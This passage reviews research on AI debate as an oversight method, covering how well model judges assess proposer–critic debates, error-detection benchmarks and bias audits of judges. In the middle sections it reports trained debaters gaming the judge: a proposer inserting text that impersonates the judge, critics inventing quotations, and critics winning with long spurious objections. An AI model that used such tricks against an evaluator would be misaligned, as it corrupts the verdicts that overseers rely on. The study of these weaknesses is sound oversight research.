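Debate significantly outperformed consultancy in the first two pairings, which brings the total to five successes in eight. But consultancy was a poor baseline here, because the proposer's defence of its own answer misled all three judges. Full debate gained 5 points over the answer alone in the first pairing, made no difference in the second and lost 5 points in the third. For gpt-oss-20B, the critic at best offset the harm from the proposer's speeches. On the programming problems and grid puzzles, by contrast, debate beat both baselines in the three successful pairings.

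Too much changed between February and May to attribute the improvement to any single change. The team replaced the programming benchmark, moved to harder grids, used mostly stronger models, and changed the main measure from accuracy to macro-F1. They also dropped the version with two proposers after realising that those debaters had little reason to engage with each other. One judge, Qwen3-4B, was used in both studies. It got no benefit from debate on code in May either, even with a much stronger debater and a cleaner benchmark, which suggests that better labels alone did not produce the improvement.

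### A better critic, and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only when the judge checks what the critic says and the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer.

To test the first condition, they treat the critic's decision to agree or disagree as a verdict, calculate its macro-F1, and subtract the macro-F1 of the judge that saw only the answer. Calculated from the published rates, the difference is about 20 points for the larger Qwen pairing, 18 for Gemini and 12 for Opus. For the two pairings that did not benefit from debate, it is about −6 (gpt-oss) and +1. In all five pairings, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this simpler measure alone does not predict whether debate will help.

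In the three successful pairings, judges that had read the critic's output scored within 3 points of the critic, so they had picked up most of its skill, along with its mistakes. Most of those mistakes were missed errors, since the critics rarely objected to a correct answer (at most 1.7% of debates on grids, and between 3.0% and 10.7% on code).

For the second condition, Claude Opus read samples of the judges' verdicts and answered a questionnaire about each verdict, including whether the judge had done its own derivation. The shares of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own were as follows.

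| Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

Two cases from the programming debates show the difference. In the first, a problem asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given sum. The proposer's program rejected only sums below *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, worked through the examples in the problem statement, found no fault and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it itself, constructed an input that neither debater had tried, and rejected the program.

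In the second case, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the correct output was 1. The critic named that input but was wrong about what the program would print. gpt-oss-20B replied with a table in which the program had a special rule for zero and printed 1. The program had no such rule, and the judge accepted it with a stated confidence of 0.99.

gpt-oss-20B is a reasoning model, and it usually checked answers for itself when no critic was present. It therefore had both the training and at least some of the ability to check, and used them much less when another model offered an opinion. This is good evidence that reasoning training is not sufficient to make a judge examine a debate. It does not tell us how much such training helps, because the study has no pair of judges that differ only in whether they reason.

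The size of the drop should be treated with some caution, however, because no human checked the questionnaire results and the samples were small (51 to 89 verdicts per figure on code). A judge can also check a claim in its hidden reasoning and leave the check out of its written verdict, which might help explain why gpt-oss-20B's macro-F1 on code stayed the same while its visible checking fell sharply. But the drop was similar among its wrong verdicts, where the reviewing model found some checking in 35% under consultancy and in none under debate.

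Judges that check often are not necessarily independent of the critic either. The team later compared the judges' recall, the share of cases they labelled correctly, on problems where the critic was right and where it was wrong. Qwen3.5-35B, which checked nearly everything, had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. For gpt-oss-20B, the figures were 0.90 and 0.56. Some of the drop is because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, but the researchers suspect that the judges were largely rubber-stamping the critic. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that good judges verify and bad ones defer.

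Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful code pairings, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A judge that checks nothing could still gain by copying a much better critic, while a judge that checked carefully would have gained little from the gpt-oss critic. The two conditions are a plausible explanation and worth measuring before using debate, but five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The judge and critic also always came from the same model family, so they may have shared blind spots that a judge from another family would not have.

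### A stronger judge or a simpler prompt

Elasky and colleagues rejudged the larger Qwen pairing's programming debates in two ways. They replaced the 35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, and they shortened the judge's instructions. The original instructions were to work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, reject a program only with a concrete failing input, and lean towards acceptance when in doubt. The shorter version left all of this out.

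| Judge and instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| 35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| 122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| 122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

Consultancy scores rose by up to 13 points, while debate scores barely changed. About half of the original gain therefore came from instructions that hurt the smaller judge when it had no critic to read. The team considers 7.3 points the more reliable estimate for this pairing.

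A better judge and a good critic are also largely substitutes for each other. The 122B judge scored 0.801 from the answer alone, not far below the 0.847 that the 35B judge reached with the critic's opening. Anyone who can use the debater itself as the judge would gain rather little from debate on these problems. Debate is mainly useful when no judge as strong as the debater is available, or when one is available but nobody trusts it.

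Instructions to verify can backfire too. In one debate where both debaters rightly called the program correct, the judge claimed that a line would corrupt the last item of a list, although the preceding line prevented that. The team suspects that requiring an independent counterexample encouraged the judge to invent one. But a prompt that suits one judge may not suit another. The simpler instructions made gpt-oss-20B worse in every format, by 2 to 7 points, partly because it more often returned verdicts that the software could not read.

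### Debaters optimised against the judge

If developers use a judge's verdicts as rewards, the debaters will learn whatever wins, including tricks that work only on that judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated the effect of such training in 2026 without training any model. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The researchers then selected the solutions the judge rated highest from increasingly large samples and checked how many were correct.

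On ten programming problems, when the judge saw only the solutions, heavier selection against it raised the proposer's win rate but lowered the share of correct solutions. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the strongest critiques as well made no measurable difference. A rebuttal from the proposer raised the share of correct solutions further on code and grid puzzles, but lowered it on formal proofs. The main results come from only 28 problems, although a second test on 30 randomly selected problems showed similar trends. Both tests measured the quality of the selected solutions, which depends on how the judge ranks them, rather than the accuracy of its verdicts.

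The main judge in this experiment answered with a single word. When the researchers let it reason first on the programming problems, the selected solutions improved in the condition without a critic and barely changed in the others. This is one of the few tests of judge reasoning on debate transcripts, and it suggests that a strong critic's argument helped this judge more than its own extra reasoning did.

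One of the published critiques also shows that a faulty calculation can convince such a judge. A proposer had guessed a formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A weak critique failed to find a counterexample, and the judge gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique tried a centre with two neighbours, where the formula gives 6, and stated that the right value is 4. The judge's estimate dropped to zero. The right value is 5, because one step reaches the first neighbour and reaching the other takes four more on average. The critic was right to reject the formula but miscalculated the value, and the judge, limited to one word, could not work through the arithmetic in its answer.

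Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went further by training the debaters with reinforcement learning. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both the proposer and the critic on competition mathematics. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout training and gave eight verdicts on each debate. The proposer's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share, so one side could gain only if the other lost, unlike in the May study. In the comparison condition, the judge saw the solution without a critic.

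The team tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts follow the truth. If the judge accepts *A* right answers, catches *C* wrong ones, misses *M* errors and raises *F* false alarms, then

MCC = (*A* · *C* − *M* · *F*) / √((*A* + *M*)(*A* + *F*)(*C* + *M*)(*C* + *F*)).

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores about 0. The judge in the earlier worked example accepted 72 right answers, caught 14 errors, missed 6 and raised 8 false alarms, which gives it a score of 0.58.

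Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training. The proposer learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. The proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and did not decline afterwards, whereas without a critic it peaked at 72.6% and then declined. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%.

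This result depended on a limit of 50 to 150 words per critique. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, whether or not the proposer was right. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads to hacking the judge unless the rules restrain the players. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) on easier problems, in which the proposer became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

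They also trained debaters against a weakened version of the judge, which could not reason before its verdict and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge's MCC was lower and less stable. The critic learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution and accusing the proposer of misreading the question. This judge was easily swayed, and a rebuttal made it more reliable, although rebuttals had shown no advantage with the standard judge. The May finding that rebuttals add nothing might therefore not apply to weak judges that face trained critics. The comparison also supports the view that a judge's own reasoning protects it from being swayed, but each judge faced debaters trained against it, so the two did not read the same transcripts.

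In a final experiment, the team trained only the critic and gave it the true answers to learn from. The critic learned reasonably well when it was rewarded for labelling solutions correctly, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for getting the frozen judge to the correct verdict. The researchers do not know whether this was because the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or because they were too hard to change.

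## Tests against human annotations of errors and speeches

In the debates described so far, a program or an answer key usually showed which side was right. Many texts can't be checked this way, so researchers ask people to mark the errors or rate the quality, then measure how well a judge agrees with those annotations.

### Debates over whether a response contains an error

RealMistake, a benchmark that Ryo Kamoi and colleagues released in 2024, contains responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 that people checked for errors. The models had three tasks: writing a math word problem that meets a list of requirements, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question is answerable. About 62% of GPT-4's responses and 80% of Llama 2's contain an error.

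*Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind JudgeLRM) tested two kinds of debate on these responses. Two models first assess a response separately, then debate for two rounds whether it contains an error. A judge, normally the same model as the first debater, reads the transcript and decides.

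In a competitive debate, each debater tries to win. In a collaborative debate, each debater still defends one side but is told to find what the other has missed and accept valid points. Each must also quote the task's requirements, name a possible weakness in its own argument and state its confidence. Software marks the exact quotations for the judge.

Chen and colleagues report that collaborative debate improved on a single model by up to 4%, while competitive debate was up to 15% worse, but some losses in their results are much larger. On GPT-4's responses, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 alone, 86.3 after collaborative debates with Llama-3.1-70B and 57.3 after competitive ones. It scored 24.9 after competitive debates with DeepSeek-R1.

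These are F2 scores, which penalise missed errors more than false alarms. If *P* is the precision of the alarms and *R* is the share of flawed responses caught,

F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*).

This is a poor measure for a test set in which most responses are flawed. A judge that rejects every response has an *R* of 1 and a *P* of about 0.62, so it scores 0.89. That is higher than the score of any model or debate on GPT-4's responses, and about the same as the human annotators' average of 0.894.

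Chen and colleagues also report F1 scores, and the two scores together show how many responses each judge rejected. The table combines the word problems and the answerability task. It omits fact verification because the scores for that task don't fit the stated number of flawed responses.

| Judge | Procedure | Flawed responses caught (of 174) | Sound responses rejected (of 106) | Balanced accuracy |
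|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Alone | 153 | 83 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Collaborative, with Llama-3.1-70B | 165 | 90 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Competitive, with Llama-3.1-70B | 91 | 41 | 57% |
| QwQ-32B | Alone | 122 | 33 | 69% |
| QwQ-32B | Collaborative, with DeepSeek-R1 | 140 | 37 | 73% |
| QwQ-32B | Competitive, with DeepSeek-R1 | 65 | 26 | 56% |

GPT-4o-mini was hardly better than chance at telling flawed responses from sound ones under any procedure. Collaborative debate made it reject more of both, which raised its F2 score, and competitive debate made it reject fewer of both, which lowered the score. Its ability to distinguish them barely changed.

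The results for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, are better evidence that the form of the debate matters. After collaborative debates with another reasoning model, it caught 18 more flawed responses and raised only 4 more false alarms. After competitive debates, it missed well over half of the flawed responses, and its balanced accuracy fell by 13 points.

The comparison between the two kinds of debate may not be entirely fair, however. Under the published algorithm for collaborative debate, the models debate only if their first verdicts differ, and otherwise the shared verdict stands. The competitive debates can't have followed this rule. On the word problems, GPT-4o-mini alone caught 85 of the 87 flawed responses and Llama-3.1-70B alone caught 86, so both must have caught at least 84 of the same responses. Yet competitive debate caught only 57. One of the models must often have had to argue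 that a response was sound after both had found an error in it. Some of collaborative debate's advantage may come from not debating the cases where the models already agree.

The choice of models also affects the results. When Llama-3.1-70B debated GPT-4o-mini competitively and also judged the debates, its F2 score was 80.2, slightly below the 81.7 it got alone. When two copies of GPT-4o-mini debated, even collaborative debate did worse than the single model, which scored 82.2. The debates' average scores were about 81 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 74 with the weaker Mistral-7B. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gains depend on using different models, which tend to make different mistakes.

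Another test checked whether the methods found the same errors as people did, using the word problems and debates between Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1. Errors in the required number format were the most informative category. Llama alone identified 17.6% of them, R1 alone and competitive debate 38.2% each, and collaborative debate 44.1%. Across the five categories, collaborative debate beat R1 alone in two and equalled it in three. A judge can therefore reject nearly every flawed response and still miss many of the errors that people marked.

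### Why the debaters' instructions matter to the judge

Chen and colleagues explain the difference between the protocols with a model of an ideal judge. The judge starts with some odds that the response contains an error and updates them after each argument:

odds after = odds before × P(argument given an error) / P(argument given no error).

Suppose a critic objects to 90% of flawed responses and 30% of sound ones. An objection then triples the odds of an error, so a judge that started at 50% should now be 75% sure there is one. But if the critic is instructed to object every time, an objection alone is no evidence of an error, and the judge has to rely on the objection's content.

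In the theory of competitive debate, the debaters argue either side so well that the judge learns nothing from the content. The judge's best strategy is then to ignore the debate and decide from the models' first assessments. Real judges don't do this. In one competitive debate, a debater misread the task and claimed that "including the cost of the scooter is unnecessary". Other debaters used a very confident tone or moved the argument to side issues.

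This theory explains how competition could hurt, but doesn't prove that competition must hurt. It assumes that a false case can be made to look as good as a true one, whereas Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in the hope that lies would be harder to defend than to refute. The theoretical advantage of collaboration also depends on the debaters trying to give the judge as much information as possible. A real model may not do this even when prompted to.

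The theory helps explain why the proposer-critic debates in the May study could work. A critic that is free to agree gives the judge information just by choosing a side. But collaboration can hide information. Chen and colleagues tested a third protocol, in which the models seek a consensus, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B scored 75.4 with it. If the judge receives only the points that both models accept, it misses their disagreements, which are often the best clue to where an error is.

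The detailed rules for collaborative debate made less difference. Removing the quotation checks, the confidence statements and the self-criticism lowered these two models' score only slightly, from 86.3 to 85.6.

### Faults in how a speaker argues

A judge can also look for faults in how a speaker argues, such as failing to answer an objection. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, used QwQ-32B this way to evaluate AI tutors. Each tutor discusses a fallacious passage from a US presidential debate with a student who defends it.

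To check the judge, the team generated 100 ten-round dialogues with a simulated student. QwQ-32B and three human annotators looked for eight faults in the tutor, such as drifting off topic, giving in to the student, failing to refute a bad argument and not asking for evidence. The annotators discussed their disagreements and agreed on one set of labels.

For each fault, the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with these labels on 30 dialogues, half of which had the fault. The F1 scores averaged more than 73%. Because people had found the long dialogues hard to assess, the researchers then inspected the annotators' labels again. After this check, they put the judge's accuracy at 80% or more for every fault.

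An accuracy of 80% is clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but it represents only 24 correct verdicts out of 30. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The people who did the second inspection might also have favoured the judge if they could see its verdicts.

Giving in too easily and failing to refute a bad argument are also faults in a debate critic, so these results are somewhat relevant to AI debates. But QwQ-32B was assessing the tutor's behaviour and didn't have to discover that the passage was fallacious. A tutor could also avoid all eight faults and still make a factual mistake.

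*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) assesses the speeches in AI debates, but without human labels. In the experiment, one copy of GPT-4o-mini argues for a range of scores for a school essay and another challenges its reading. GPT-5-mini then rates each speech on whether it follows its instructions, justifies its claims and refers to specific evidence. It also flags critical failures, such as invented evidence or serious contradictions.

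The study tests whether a debater's own confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to the words it wrote, predicts those flags. The measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flagged speech looks more suspect than a randomly chosen unflagged one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.804 for the first speaker and 0.634 for the challenger. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried many ways of summarising confidence and reported the strongest.

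These numbers measure how well one model's confidence predicts another model's verdicts, not how accurate those verdicts are. If GPT-5-mini overlooks an invented quotation, the study counts that speech as free of critical failures, and a confidence measure that flagged the speech would score lower. Keramati and colleagues plan to compare several judges, but agreement between models would not show that their verdicts were correct.

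### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether a judge can identify the first wrong step in a solution to a mathematics problem, or recognize that every step is correct.

The benchmark's task is to find the first error because the steps after it are hard to label. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that these steps inherit the mistake, so it is unclear whether they count as correct on their own. In the coat example, it is simpler to call the solution sound up to step 1 and unsound from step 2 onwards.

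The score combines the share *a* of flawed solutions in which the judge names the right step and the share *b* of sound solutions that it accepts. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains that this balances sensitivity to errors against false alarms. The formula is

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

A judge that rejects 70% of flawed solutions and accepts 90% of sound ones scores 0.79 if it names the right step every time it rejects a flawed solution. If it names the right step only half the time, it correctly locates the error in 35% of flawed solutions and its score falls to 0.50, although its verdicts are the same.

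Most recent ProcessBench scores are for process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution, rather than for judges that write out a verdict. These scores vary a great deal with the training data. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports an average of 27.7 out of 100 for a reward model whose training labels came from Monte Carlo sampling, which rates a step by how often attempts to continue from it reach the right answer. The model scored 35.2 on the school-level problems in GSM8K and 17.9 on olympiad problems. It is a baseline that the paper's own method beats, so its scores don't show the best that models could do in 2026.

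*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a model with large-scale training on labelled steps had the best overall ProcessBench result in its comparison, while a model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels scored very low. This suggests that rewarding only the final verdict, as in the training of some judges described earlier, may not be enough to teach a judge to find the faulty step. However, these experiments tested reward models, not those judges.

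### Finding who made the mistake, and when

A debate has several speakers, so a judge may also need to identify whose mistake led to a wrong result. Who&When tests this with records of groups of AI agents failing at tasks. The evaluator must name the agent responsible and the decisive step, which *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) defines as the step where the failure becomes unrecoverable. According to *StepFinder* (2026), the benchmark has 126 records from automatically generated systems and 58 from hand-crafted ones.

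In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o read each of the 58 hand-crafted records as a whole. It named the right agent in 59.8% of them but the right step in only 6.9%, or about four records. Naming the agent is easier partly because these records involve only 5.7 agents on average, and any step by the right agent counts. A judge can therefore blame the right agent for something that was not the decisive mistake.

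Other methods do better at finding the step. *DeFA* (2026) tested a procedure on all 184 records together, going through each record one step at a time. In three sets of results, the procedure found the right agent in 41% to 47% of cases and the exact step in 22% to 27%. It came within three steps of the right step in about 60% of cases.

That three-step tolerance makes the task much easier in a short record. In a ten-step record, a judge that always answers "step 5" is counted as correct whenever the mistake is anywhere from step 2 to step 8. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore recommends comparing every score with a baseline that uses only the position of the steps. If decisive mistakes tend to occur at similar places in the records, a method can score well without analyzing what went wrong.

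Who&When also does not test whether a judge can recognise a sound record, because every record in it ends in failure and the evaluator already knows that something went wrong. A judge that invents errors in good work could therefore get a perfect score. ProcessBench includes sound solutions, which makes it a better test of a debate judge in this respect, but each of its solutions has only one author.

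Who&When Pro, a larger successor, is a little closer to debate. *BLADE* (2026) tests on its records from DyLAN, a system in which agents debate to produce an answer. Each annotation gives an agent and a round, and the evaluator is correct if it picks that agent's turn in that round. These debates are meant to produce answers rather than inform a judge, but tracing an error to a particular speech is a similar task. Much of the difficulty seems to come from having several agents, since *CoEvo-RSI* excludes single-agent records on the grounds that methods already get nearly all of them right.

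An error may also have more than one reasonable label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which experts can attribute the same failure to different causes and give their reasons. Suppose the critic in the coat debate had accepted the price of 80 euros. One annotator might blame the proposer's false step, and another might blame the critic, whose job was to catch it. A judge that disagrees with a single label in such a case is not necessarily wrong.

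### Rating debate speeches

The most extensive comparison of judge models with people on debate speeches measures quality instead of errors. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) uses 631 opening speeches on 76 topics, averaging 614 words each. IBM had collected them to evaluate Project Debater, a system built to debate people. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and the rest came from automated systems, some of which joined arguments written by people.

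Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5 on how much they agreed that it was a good opening speech supporting the topic. Sternlicht and colleagues gave 23 models nearly the same instructions. They tested only prompted models, not judges trained specifically for evaluation.

They measured agreement in two ways. The first is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two raters agree on a proportion *p* of the speeches and chance alone would produce agreement on a proportion *e*, then

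κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

For example, agreement on 70% of speeches when 50% would be expected by chance gives a kappa of 0.4. The study uses a weighted version, in which a difference of one point counts less than a difference of four. It calculates kappa for pairs of people who rated at least 50 speeches in common, then replaces one person in each pair with a model and recalculates it.

The second measure, Kendall's tau, compares a judge's ranking of speeches with the average of the 15 human ratings. It is the share of speech pairs that the judge puts in the same order as people do, minus the share it reverses. Tau is less noisy than kappa because it uses the whole dataset, and it is not affected by how generous a judge is overall.

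Some judges agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another, and Qwen-72B did slightly better. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did consistently badly. Above that size, kappa and tau sometimes ordered the models differently. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than Llama-3.1-70B because its scores were distributed more like human scores, but it had a lower tau because it ranked the speeches less well.

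Reasoning models had no clear advantage. OpenAI's o3 scored lower on tau than other large models, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the study also classes as a reasoning model, was the best judge in its family. These models differ in much more than reasoning, so o3's result doesn't show that reasoning made it worse. In a separate test, asking the judges to write a sentence or two of justification before giving a score helped most of the larger models slightly and hurt some of the smaller ones. Some of the harm may have occurred because the small models more often gave answers the software could not read.

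The stronger judges also gave lower scores than people did, particularly to automated speeches. Qwen-72B and the human raters both gave the human speeches an average of about 4, but Qwen-72B gave speeches by GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. A judge that ranks speeches well may still pass or fail the wrong ones. With a pass mark of 3, Qwen-72B would reject most of the GPT-2 speeches, although people on average found them just acceptable.

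Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. All five judges they had selected for high agreement with people rated these above the speeches by human experts. A model's preference for its own writing can't fully explain this, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B also preferred them. The style may have helped, because the GPT-4.1 speeches are neatly organised texts, while the human ones are transcripts of recordings. No people rated the new speeches, so it is unknown whether people would agree with the judges.

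The study also combined the scores of several judges. Combining three weak judges (GPT-4.1-nano, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) raised tau by about 5 points. Combining all the judges with a tau above 0.5 made no difference, perhaps because strong judges tend to make the same mistakes. So a panel helped on this task only when its members were weak judges. That gain was in agreement about quality, and it isn't evidence that panels detect errors better.

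### What agreement with raters can show about errors

Agreement with human ratings of speech quality is useful for ruling out judges. A model that can't distinguish a coherent 600-word speech from a string of loosely connected arguments is unlikely to follow a debate with several speeches. The poor results of the smallest models are therefore a reason not to use them as debate judges.

High agreement with the human raters is weaker evidence that a judge detects errors. The raters were told to imagine themselves in the audience and give one overall score, which mixes style, relevance, factual accuracy and the strength of the arguments. They were not asked to look for false claims, so if they missed an invented statistic, a judge that also missed it would agree with them.

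A judge that notices the error may score worse than one that misses it. Suppose people give one speech a 4 and another a 3, and the first contains such a statistic. A judge that gives the first speech a 2 because of the error, and the second a 3, ranks the pair in the opposite order, and its tau falls. This could happen to a careful reasoning model, though there is no evidence that it explains o3's result. To find out, people would need to check the factual claims and mark errors separately from the ratings.

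The speeches also contain no replies, which Sternlicht and colleagues list as a limitation of their data. A debate judge has to decide whether an objection is valid and whether the other side has answered it, and this is where gpt-oss-20B failed in the programming debates. Other researchers have asked models to choose the winner of a whole debate, which includes the replies but adds problems such as the effect of speaking order.

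## Audits of bias: order, length, style and the judge's own text

An audit tests whether a judge's verdicts depend on features that should not matter, such as speaking order, the length or layout of a speech, or which model wrote it. The auditors change one of these features, keep the content the same, and count how many verdicts change. They don't need to know the right answer, because a judge that picks different winners from the same two texts must be wrong at least once. Most audits use pairs of answers, and only a few use debate transcripts.

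### An order swap, worked through

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, such as 75 and 80 euros for the coat, with one right answer in each pair. It sees every pair twice, once in each order.

| The judge picks | Pairs | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| the right answer both times | 70 | 140 of 140 |
| the wrong answer both times | 10 | 0 of 20 |
| whichever answer comes first | 16 | 16 of 32 |
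| whichever answer comes second | 4 | 4 of 8 |

The order decides the verdict in 20 of the 100 pairs, so the flip rate is 20%. Position bias is usually defined as the share of verdicts that go to the first answer, minus one half. Here the first answer wins 112 of 200 verdicts (80 from the consistent pairs and 32 from the order-dependent ones), or 56%, so the position bias is 0.06. If the 20 order-dependent pairs had split evenly between favoring the first answer and favoring the second, the position bias would be zero, but the flip rate would still be 20%.

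If the judge answers the same 200 questions again and repeats every verdict, its test-retest reliability is perfect, even though 40 verdicts are wrong both times. Swapping the answer order exposes only 20 of these errors, because the other 20 come from pairs where the judge prefers the wrong answer in either order. A judge that always picked the first answer would also be perfectly repeatable, but it would have the largest possible position bias, 0.5.

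Judge models also change some verdicts by chance. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore send each original prompt twice and subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change when the prompt is altered. If a swap changes 12% of verdicts and repetition changes 5%, the excess for the swap is 7 percentage points.

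### Order effects in current judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, audited 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers with human preferences. Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-highest bias, at 0.125. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, so a real judge can be repeatable but wrong, like the one in the example.

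Extended reasoning reduces bias less reliably than Norman and colleagues expected. They predicted a bias below 0.05 for three models that reason before answering, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro met the prediction, at 0.038. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 had 0.094. Because these three models differ from the other 18 in many ways, the earlier comparison of one Qwen model with thinking on and off is better evidence that reasoning itself reduces a judge's bias.

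*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found position bias of at most 0.04 in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The difference from the 0.125 above probably comes from the test, which put the same answer in both positions and allowed a tie. A judge can easily choose a tie when two texts are identical. Order matters more when the texts differ and the choice is close, so the MT-Bench figures are a better guide to how a judge treats two opposing speeches.

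Newer judges do well on this test. Lukassen and colleagues tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, by swapping the order of the answers in 439 pairs. The excess was at most 6 points for these models, compared with at least 21 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

They mainly tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. At least five of the eight tested are language models fine-tuned for this purpose. All eight changed verdicts with the order, by up to 24 points, although the prompt told them to ignore it. Claims about what most people preferred also influenced the decision models more. When a note claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 of 100 verdicts beyond chance, while two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27. The lack of a written explanation is one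 possible cause, but the fine-tuning and the form of the request also differed.

### Longer answers

Results on length bias conflict, mostly because researchers measure it differently. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.011 between the verdict and the difference in length between two answers, for every judge. This test is weak because the answers also differed in quality. If the longer answers happened to be worse, their lower quality could hide a preference for length.

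Soumik had a model expand 50 short answers to almost three times their length without adding facts, so the content stayed roughly fixed. He scored each judge by the share of its verdicts that favored the longer version minus the share that favored the shorter one. He scored style the same way, using 50 answers written both in plain prose and in markdown with headings, bold type and lists.

| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain prose |
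|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Three judges preferred padded answers, and Claude slightly preferred shorter ones. When Soumik instead cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of cases, so they could recognise missing content regardless of how they scored padding.

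The judges of 2026 may have overcorrected for length. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, all five were biased against padding when it was added to the better answer, so a debater with the better case can now lose by being long-winded. However, both answers in these pairs reached the right result, and the "better" one was only clearer. A changed verdict therefore meant that the judge rated the writing differently, which is less serious than accepting a wrong answer.

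Outside such controlled pairs, longer answers still tend to do well. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places out of eight. Some of that gain may be deserved, because a longer medical answer can cover more. Length may also have helped the debate critics that Kenton and colleagues trained without a word limit, though longer objections can also contain more spurious points.

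### Layout, tone and citations

The preference for markdown in Soumik's table is much larger than any order effect he found. A score of +0.76 corresponds to 88% of verdicts for markdown and 12% for prose if the judge never calls a tie. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time.

Formatting can make a technical answer easier to read, so Soumik checked whether people shared the judges' preference for markdown. On 30 pairs, two annotators chose markdown in 57% of their verdicts, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97%. The human figure is rough because Soumik was one of the annotators and the two agreed on barely half the pairs. The gap is still large enough to suggest that readability doesn't fully explain the judges' preference.

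In a debate, this could favour a proposer who presents a false derivation in numbered steps over a critic who objects in one plain sentence. Soumik's pairs had the same content, so they do not show that layout would outweigh an error the judge has noticed. Lukassen and colleagues provide some evidence on this from the typed decision models, which gave probabilities with their verdicts. On most tests, irrelevant changes mainly affected verdicts the models were unsure of, flipping 30% of those given with a probability below 0.6 and only 3% of those above 0.9.

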